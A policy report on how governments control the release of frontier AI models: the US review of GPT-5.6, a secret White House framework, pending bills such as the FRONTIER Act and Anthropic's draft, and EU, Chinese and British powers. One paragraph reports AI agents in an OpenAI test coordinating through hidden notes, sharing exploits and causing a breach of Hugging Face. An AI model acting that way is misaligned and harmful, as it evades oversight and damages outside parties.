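The preview covered all three versions of GPT-5.6. The strongest, Sol, came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one test of hacking skill. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The middle version, Terra, performed at about the level of GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. OpenAI reported hacking improvements in all three versions, so officials may have had a reason to hold back Terra too, but nobody has publicly given one.

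CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later, 13 days after the preview began. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official rejected that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

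The following week the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where government and industry find and fix software flaws together. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. One of its two sources said future early releases would need explicit government approval of each partner, and a source said the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of these approvals. If so, the clearinghouse's role had expanded beyond the order, which told it to coordinate scans and repairs and did not mention choosing a developer's customers. The White House repeated its denial to CNBC.

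### A finished framework that few people have read

The White House said it had completed the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials went over the final version on August 4 with those three and a few other large companies, which agreed to it.

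Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people at or near that meeting. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either term. This seems broader than the order, which counts only hacking skill, though the classified threshold may still determine which models are covered in practice. Officials from several agencies review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit ones that are nearly ready for release. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Axios did not report whether those environments belong to the developer or the government. If they belong to the government, it would hold a copy of the weights for a month.

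The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the framework itself to be secret. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, since publishing it might show foreign spies which attacks the NSA worries about most. It is harder to see how an adversary would benefit from knowing how long a review lasts, who signs off on it or what a developer can do if it disagrees.

Campaigners tried to get the framework's text through the courts and public pressure. On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Protect Democracy (2026), the National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records, although the administration had finished the framework less than three weeks earlier. The group sued, arguing in its *Office of the National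 Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that it could not wait because new models were already going through the review.

On September 9, 28 organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that he might have to withhold some parts, but argued that Congress needed to see the framework while drafting its own rules and that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench them. On the day of the August meeting, Semafor had pointed out that a company that wasn't there might have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms it had never seen.

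Conner still described the framework as unpublished in mid-October, and no news of its publication had followed by early December.

### Four conditions for a de facto license

A de facto license exists when developers wait for government approval although no law requires it. Almost any request from a powerful official can look like one, so the claim needs conditions that evidence could show to be false:

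1. The developer waits for an answer before it acts.
2. Refusing carries a credible penalty.
3. The state chooses who gets access.
4. No developer can leave the scheme freely.

OpenAI meets the condition of waiting for permission with GPT-5.6. A limited release does not by itself show this, since Anthropic held back Mythos in April by its own choice. But Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts how Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch" and called the change "bad news". The broad launch came only after the extra tests and the reported green light.

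It is less clear whether developers still wait now that the framework exists. If a company may release its model on day 31 whatever officials think, the review resembles a merger notification, in which the government must act or let the deal go ahead. If the company waits until officials are satisfied, the 30 days are only a target. Neither the published order nor the people who described the framework to reporters settled this.

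A voluntary review can work as a license when developers face a credible penalty for staying out. The June order to Anthropic showed every developer how quickly Commerce could take a model off the market, and OpenAI agreed to the limited preview within two weeks. In July, Kessler told Congress that BIS had tools to limit the spread of models from developers outside the review, which is close to an explicit threat.

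The Center for American Progress goes further, saying the administration punishes companies that do not comply with its requests. The record only partly supports this, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before its release. A developer could conclude from the June order that resisting alarmed officials is dangerous, but not that Commerce would act against a company merely for skipping the review. The order's weak legal basis does little to reduce the threat's effect, given the risk of prosecution.

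For 13 days, the government appears to have had the final say over who could use GPT-5.6. OpenAI's phrase about sharing its partners' participation could also describe a looser arrangement, but Altman's memo to employees is more specific, and he had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own staff. After July 9 anyone could sign up, so officials controlled only early access.

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers, which is some later evidence of the same practice. The Center for American Progress argues that, without public rules, an administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one. Nobody has reported anything like this. But a developer that depended on the same officials for its next release would find it hard to oppose such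 a choice, and the public would probably not hear of it.

**Leaving.** This condition has the least evidence either way. No leading developer is known to have refused a review or withdrawn from the scheme. They may be afraid to, or they may be content to stay. According to Axios, companies with less advanced models seem to be outside the framework, but only because officials are not interested in them. A leading developer could avoid review by publishing its weights, since the framework does not cover open models, but it would be giving away the product it sells.

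The clearest test would be for a developer to launch a closed model as capable as Mythos 5 without showing it to the government first. It would be hard to argue that the review is a de facto license if nothing happened to the company, but few people would still call the review voluntary if Commerce sent the company a letter the next day.

The voluntary review of GPT-5.6 therefore worked much like a license for about two weeks. It is uncertain whether the August framework has made this routine, because the best-documented case came before it. The table compares the order's terms with what happened to OpenAI.

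| Question | The review on paper | GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Access to models above a classified threshold of hacking skill | Access to all three versions, including one about as capable as a model already on sale |
| Which act needs permission? | None | In practice, release beyond about 20 partners |
| What happens if the state says nothing? | No legal bar to release | OpenAI waited |
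| Who decides, and by what standard? | The NSA director decides what is covered; the developer decides on release | Two White House offices and the Commerce Secretary took part, with no published standard |
| What appeal exists? | None, because no one makes a binding decision | Talks with the same officials |

A formal license would be better for developers in some ways. It would have to rest on a statute, and an applicant would normally get a decision it could challenge. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Under the voluntary review, a company cannot easily prove compliance because there is no set standard, and it receives no formal refusal that it could challenge in court.

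Courts sometimes treat a nominally voluntary request as coercive. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. One distributor stopped selling the books, and publishers sued. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, although the commission had no power to ban anything. A developer could make a similar argument about a request backed by the threat of export controls, but it would have to persuade the court that releasing its model is a form of speech, and be willing to sue the officials whose goodwill it needs.

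### The case for calling it cooperation

Altman gave a much friendlier account once GPT-5.6 was out. He told CNBC that the company had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were. He also said government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and that he expected the next release to go more smoothly (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

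A chief executive's praise for the officials is weak evidence that the review is voluntary, because the same officials will review the company's next model. The timing is better evidence. OpenAI was already showing officials the model before Anthropic's was shut down, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain why the contacts began. Companies also rarely get to edit rules they are forced to follow, and three leading developers helped edit the draft framework.

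Both sides also benefit from the review. Officials get time to prepare for a model that can find flaws in hospital or bank software. The developer gets some protection against a sudden order, since it would be awkward for Commerce to ban a model that other officials had just spent a month examining. Reported approval did not protect Fable 5, but a joint review by several agencies might offer more protection. Customers may also find a reviewed model reassuring.

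Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A voluntary scheme can bind companies in this way because they have to worry about losing the government's favor, though defenders can fairly describe the arrangement as ordinary cooperation with a large customer and regulator.

A scheme can work as a license even when companies consent to it. Established firms often like licensing because it keeps out competitors, and Altman suggested a federal licensing agency for powerful AI models to the Senate in May 2023. Ropes & Gray expects that broad participation will turn a voluntary framework into the standard everyone else has to meet, and that selected partners will gain an advantage from seeing the best models early. If so, the large developers could be cooperating willingly while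 the framework becomes compulsory for smaller ones, which had no part in writing it.

### Models kept for internal use

All of this assumes that a developer wants to release its model. The government's 30 days count back from a planned release to partners, so the period never starts if a company plans no such release. The company could still ask during development whether its model is covered, but the order doesn't require it to. Officials have asked for models that are nearly ready for launch, so employees may have been using a model for months before the government sees it.

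The framework may even encourage companies to keep models to themselves. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, which Nolan took to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company could avoid losing some use of its best model for up to 30 days by not submitting it. But the Axios report is ambiguous. The order calls for safeguards against insiders who might leak or steal a submitted model, so the limits could apply mainly to the copy that officials are testing, and the developer's engineers could keep using their own.

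A model can harm people outside the company before it is released. In early May 2026, during tests of an unreleased model, OpenAI's agents struggled with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers later traced the breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face to this behavior. A review just before launch would have come too late to prevent the breach.

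By November, permanently internal models had become a real possibility. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) lists the three options employees were debating: keeping future frontier models internal, selling narrower products with limited outside access, or no longer training more powerful models. Anthropic responded, according to Mills, that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

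A developer that kept a model for internal use would give up sales, so it would have a strong reason to release something eventually. But it could use the internal model to write code and run experiments, train a weaker model partly on the internal model's answers, and submit only the weaker one for review. Officials could then examine every product the company sold and still know little about its most capable system.

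Export law covers part of this activity, such as work by foreign employees or copies on the lab's own servers abroad. In both cases, BIS's power depends on who uses the model or where it runs, not on how dangerous it is. A team of American citizens could run the world's most powerful model on servers in Virginia for years without any of the export permissions BIS can require.

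## Bills that would license or block frontier models

Some recent bills in Congress would give the government power over models that never leave their developer's servers. The proposals follow four designs. The narrowest requires a license only for sending weights abroad. A much broader one bars developers from releasing any model unless they take part in a federal program. A third lets developers release models when they like, but requires outside assessment and allows an official to halt a dangerous model. The fourth requires officials to ask a court to halt it.

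None of these proposals has become law. At the end of November, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described federal AI legislation as largely stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers when the new Congress convenes in January. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### A license to send weights abroad

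In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act with members of both parties. It would have amended ECRA to let BIS require a license to export "covered" AI systems. Until BIS wrote its own definition, the term would have included systems that could seriously endanger national security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. The bill did not use a compute threshold. Existing export procedures and penalties would have applied, including the 90-day timetable, prison terms of up to 20 years for willful violations and an appeal within the Commerce Department.

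Unlike a compute threshold, this test would have left each developer to judge whether its model, or a modified version of it, was dangerous enough to need a license.

The committee approved the bill 43 to 3, but it expired in January 2025 without becoming law. BIS published ECCN 4E091 that month without the bill, so it was less necessary than its supporters had thought, at least for closed weights.

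### Federal clearance before release

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a model bill to govern the development and deployment of advanced AI. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* quotes Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute, who called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint".

Of the bills introduced in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to requiring a license to release a model. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the company's size. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model, even as open source, without complying. The penalty would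 be at least $1 million a day.

The power to demand the weights is broader than any power in the export rules. The bill would also require the department to develop options for managing superintelligence, including possible nationalization.

Yet the bill leaves out much of what makes a license work, including a deadline for the tests, a passing score and a special appeal. Read literally, it requires a developer to take part in testing but not to pass. A company could argue that it complies once it has joined and handed over everything officials asked for, but the department could answer that taking part means waiting for the results. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee and has not passed it.

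### Outside assessment and emergency orders

The main frontier-safety bill in the House began as part of a much larger discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. According to Grande (2026), in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. LawAI, a legal research group, says that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state laws, and that Trahan said Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her.

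On July 23 the two of them and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of that framework, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no later action.

The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties as the developer grows:

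- Every developer of such a model publishes a report on its capabilities and risks before or when releasing it, and reports serious incidents, including theft of the weights.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also publishes a safety framework and undergoes an annual audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire a federally licensed verifier with continuing access to its records.

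The verifier judges whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A new under secretary at Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a very capable model trained efficiently could fall below them, as it could under ECCN 4E091.

A developer would not need the verifier's approval to release a model, but the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use on finding a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from help with a weapon, from an attack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or from a model escaping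 control.

A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, where Commerce has to justify the order, and gets a decision within 30 days. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it with new findings. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators face up to ten years in prison.

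No judge could review a provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one, except in constitutional challenges to the law itself. After the final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

Other proposals use parts of the same design. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in court. No text was public. The talks may change in January, when Thune stops being majority leader and Cruz loses the chair of the Commerce Committee. That committee's top Democrat published her own framework on catastrophic risk in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp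 Down On AI Harms*. A bipartisan House bill from Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### Blocking a model only through a court

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model's release or use only by petitioning a federal court and proving a foreseeable and imminent risk. Its casualty and damage figures match the FRONTIER Act's, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

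Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, traces the draft to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework would cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to write safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Outside evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

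The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*) says this would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A sensible judge would probably consider that harm anyway, but the wording still favors the developer.

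Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*) replies that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so officials should take the model down first and argue afterwards. They disagree about whether losing a safe product for a few weeks is worse than leaving a dangerous one available for that long.

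| | ENFORCE Act (2024) | AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | FRONTIER Act (2026) | Anthropic draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Exporters of AI systems with dangerous capabilities | Developers above 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger ones | Probably developers above 10^25 operations that also pass a revenue or spending test |
| What must they file? | An export license application | Whatever the Energy Department requests, including weights | Risk and incident reports; larger firms add a safety framework and audits | A safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports |
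| How long does the state have? | Up to 90 days, with some pauses | No limit | No review period; orders last 45 days, then 90 | No review period; Commerce must go to court |
| What is the standard for refusal? | Left to BIS | None stated | Imminent catastrophic risk, as Commerce finds | Imminent catastrophic risk, as a judge finds |
| What is the penalty? | Export-law fines and prison | At least $1 million a day | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order, and prison | At least contempt of court for defying an order |
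| What appeal exists? | Within Commerce | Ordinary lawsuit | Hearing at Commerce, then a court | Ordinary appeal to a higher court |

### One release under four designs

Suppose an American company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Over three years it has earned $8 billion and spent $12 billion on AI. It wants to immediately copy the weights to its own data center in Norway and start selling access to the public in 20 days. On day 12 an outside evaluator finds that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen.

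Under the ENFORCE Act, if BIS required a license for the model, the copy would probably miss the launch. BIS has nine days to refer an application and the other departments have 30 more, which runs to day 39. Whatever the evaluator found, the company could still release the model from servers in Virginia on day 20 without permission, and people in Norway could use it, unless Congress also extended export controls to remote access.

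The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have nearly the opposite effect. The company could send the weights to Norway immediately, because it would not be giving anyone else access, but the release would depend on the Energy Department's program. If the tests were still running on day 20, a cautious company would wait, while a bolder one might go ahead with the release and accept the fine. The minimum fine is $1 million a day and the company earns about $7 million a day, although a court could impose more than the minimum.

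Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would need no permission for either step. But once the verifier concluded on day 12 that the risk was imminent, it would have to tell Commerce by day 15. If Commerce served a provisional order on day 16 and the company asked for a hearing the next day, the decision would be due by day 47. A final order issued then could last until day 137, and the company could bring an ordinary challenge in court only at that point. The order might not cover an idle copy in Norway, because the bill counts storage as a source of catastrophic risk but lets Commerce restrict only development, deployment and internal use.

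Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would also report by day 15. Commerce would then have five days to write a petition and persuade a judge. If it failed, the release would go ahead, though a later order could still shut down a model running on the company's servers. If the company planned to publish the weights, Commerce would have only those five days to prevent their spread, because nobody could recall the copies.

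### Whom licensing would serve

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar charge against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023. The worry is that licenses would be too expensive for rich companies' challengers. Huxiu makes the same criticism of Anthropic's draft, arguing that companies already at the frontier would find it cheapest to comply.

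Supporters can answer that these bills put their heaviest duties on the largest companies. A start-up that trained a model above the FRONTIER Act's threshold would have to file reports, but it would not have to hire a verifier until it had spent $10 billion on AI. This is a good answer to the charge that the bill would crush small rivals. It does not address the opposite kind of capture, in which a company helps write rules that are too easy on itself. Hashim reads Anthropic's draft this way, as a company's attempt to protect itself from a government that had already targeted it.

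### Delay and favoritism

Huxiu reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in September that the industry does not have to choose between speed and safety. In his view, a company unsure of its model should go back and fix it while the industry runs as fast as it can. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

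That objection applies fully to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which sets no deadline. It is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, under which a company waits only if it receives an order. Anthropic's Dario Amodei now proposes waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

Days before Commerce shut down Anthropic's models in June, Amodei called for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein notes. As safeguards, the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to state in each order what would end it, publish final orders, and send every order to Congress within three days. But the Secretary also runs the hearing on an order, or chooses the official who does, and appoints the under secretary who licenses the verifiers. Requiring a judge to decide before the model goes offline would be better protection. Mowshowitz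 also takes the danger of abuse seriously, but thinks a quick court challenge after the shutdown is enough.

### Who knows enough to decide

The government has few people who can evaluate a frontier model, and CAISI's budget would cover little of the work. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, favors a competitive market of private verifiers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI criticized Anthropic's draft, which lets evaluators certify themselves. He warns that, without licensing standards, auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

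The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this by requiring verifiers to be licensed. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had flagged the problem. Officials would still need the expertise to judge whether each verifier's methods are adequate. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the main penalty for carelessness would be losing the license.

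### A lawful way to stop a release

Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process. Mowshowitz agrees that a formal mechanism would be much better than the improvised shutdown of Fable 5. This is the best argument for a statute because it doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are. The Commerce Department has already blocked one model without any published test.

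Anthropic has supported binding rules since before that order. In June it said that it was time to "go beyond transparency" (Quartz, 2026) and that state laws should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous. After the leak, Cimino promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws. In early December Amodei conceded that this part had been too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as what looked like a complete bill, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said Anthropic would back compulsory testing, employee-like access for evaluators, and measures to delay or block dangerous releases, with federal law mainly as a minimum. He did not say whether officials or a judge should do the blocking. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were poorly received outside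 the company.

A new statute would bring order only if it replaced the older powers, and neither 2026 text clearly does. Anthropic's draft bars other agencies from suspending a model, but Cimino said the draft would leave export controls in place. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. A future Commerce Secretary could claim that this limit doesn't apply by citing diversion to foreign military intelligence, as the June letter to Anthropic did. The company could sue, arguing that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive, but its model might stay offline until a judge agreed.

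## What governments outside the United States can require

Most frontier developers are American companies, so Congress could bind them. Other governments usually deal with a frontier model as an import. The European Union can inspect models sold on its market and order their withdrawal. China has its own frontier developers and has drafted an export license for weights that resembles the American one of January 2025. Britain has general powers over exports and investment but no law written for AI models.

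### The European Union's power over sales

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models and puts extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A company that sells access in Paris must therefore adequately secure its weights even if it stores them in Virginia.

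Developers of new models have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act's provision on access does not mention weights. An official could argue that "technical means" include a copy of the weights, and the developer would probably answer that supervised access on its own machines is enough.

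Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may "request" that a developer reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

These powers apply only to models supplied in the EU. The Act's definition, which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces, covers commercial supply for distribution or use on the EU market, whether paid or free. The developer's nationality does not matter, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies in scope. But the powers do not cover a lab that uses a model only for its own research in California. Developers also do not need approval before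 launch, so a model stays on the market unless the Commission acts.

The EU rules also cover open-weight models above the threshold, which the American voluntary review does not. The Commission could make a developer stop offering such a model in Europe.

So far the AI Office has preferred talks to formal powers. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its tool of first choice and writes that in this respect "nothing changes in August". WSGR Data Advisor (2026) expects formal powers to be used where those talks fail. No restriction or recall of a frontier model is publicly known.

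The EU controls exports under its Dual-Use Regulation of 2021. The version of the control list that took effect in November 2025 includes quantum computers but not model weights. National authorities can still require a license for an unlisted item by informing the exporter that it may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. This works much like an is-informed letter. France could use it to stop Mistral, a Paris AI company, from sending unpublished weights to an arms maker in Myanmar. Copying the same file to Warsaw would not count as an export, because Poland is in the EU.

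### China's draft license for weights

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Chinese officials added to the catalogue technology that recommends content based on analysis of users' data. This gave Beijing a veto over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

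The procedure for restricted technology starts earlier than the American one. An exporter must get a letter of intent from the government before beginning substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer, and officials have 30 working days to decide. Once the parties sign a contract, officials have another 15 working days to issue the license.

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue and invited comments until November 15. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the criteria for large models. The core technology of a model would need a license if the model meets any one of three conditions:

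- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first condition uses the same number as ECCN 4E091, but the second covers models that the American entry would not have covered. A model with 2 trillion weights that uses only 50 billion of them at a time could be trained on 40 trillion tokens with about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is about an eighth of the American threshold, but the model would still need a license under the Chinese draft. The third condition is an attempt to measure capability directly. It is harder to plan around because a model's rank can change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

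Under the draft, developers would also need a license to export models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", and could not export models trained on the more sensitive "core data" at all.

In state television's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that restricted technology would count as exported if it moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is therefore an export, though lower-risk cases, such as the developer's own cloud, get an automatic license. Selling access through an API, an app or a website does not count as an export. The US Commerce Department had taken the opposite position in June by treating access as an export, an approach Mayer Brown called novel.

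Beijing had considered going further than the October draft, which did not restrict online access. In July, officials discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

Its treatment of open weights differs from American law. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, so Rong expects no real effect on the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, although both exceed 2 trillion parameters. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above that size, but it is closed and therefore not exempt. For models not yet published, the ministry offers an automatic license, and 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms that this would apply to future open releases. An automatic license would burden developers little, but officials would learn of each release in advance. If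 they later decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, they could withdraw the automatic treatment and keep the rest of the system. To do the same, BIS would first have to change its exclusion for published technology.

The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a license for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A general model as skilled as Mythos 5 might do both. The ministry says the controls don't cover products made with listed technologies, but it's not obvious whether such a model is the product or the technology.

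While the catalogue is under revision, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing. The headline *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) presents this as clearance. The announcement of the rule requires only information and sets no standard for refusal, so registration is formally closer to notice than to a license, although few Chinese companies would go ahead if the ministry told them to wait.

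China has used investment law to cancel a foreign takeover of an AI company. Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese agencies opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 they ordered the parties to cancel the deal. In August Manus confirmed that it was independent again. The case suggests that a Chinese developer cannot escape Beijing's control just by moving abroad, but it is not a precedent for frontier weights, because Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models.

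China separately regulates generative AI services offered to its public. Since August 2023, those that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Under the assessment's technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer, many of them about politics, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of acceptable ones. Developers need the filing to launch a service but not to do private research, and they can complete it without showing that a model's weights are safe to publish.

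### Britain's general powers

Britain's Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers control transfers of technology abroad, including electronic transfers. In April 2024 they added quantum computers and some chip technology to the control list, but not model weights. As in the EU, officials can require a license for unlisted technology by telling the exporter that it may contribute to certain weapons programs or military uses.

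The Act also bars ministers from using export controls to stop people from making information generally available to the public, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than necessary. If weights count as information, a minister who wanted to keep a British lab from posting a dangerous model would have to meet that test.

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 might be best suited to a single alarming case. It lets the government block deals that give someone control of a sensitive asset, including software or a trade secret. In July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could do the same if a London lab agreed to license its weights to a buyer they distrusted. The Act would be of little use against a lab that released its own model or a customer who only sends prompts.

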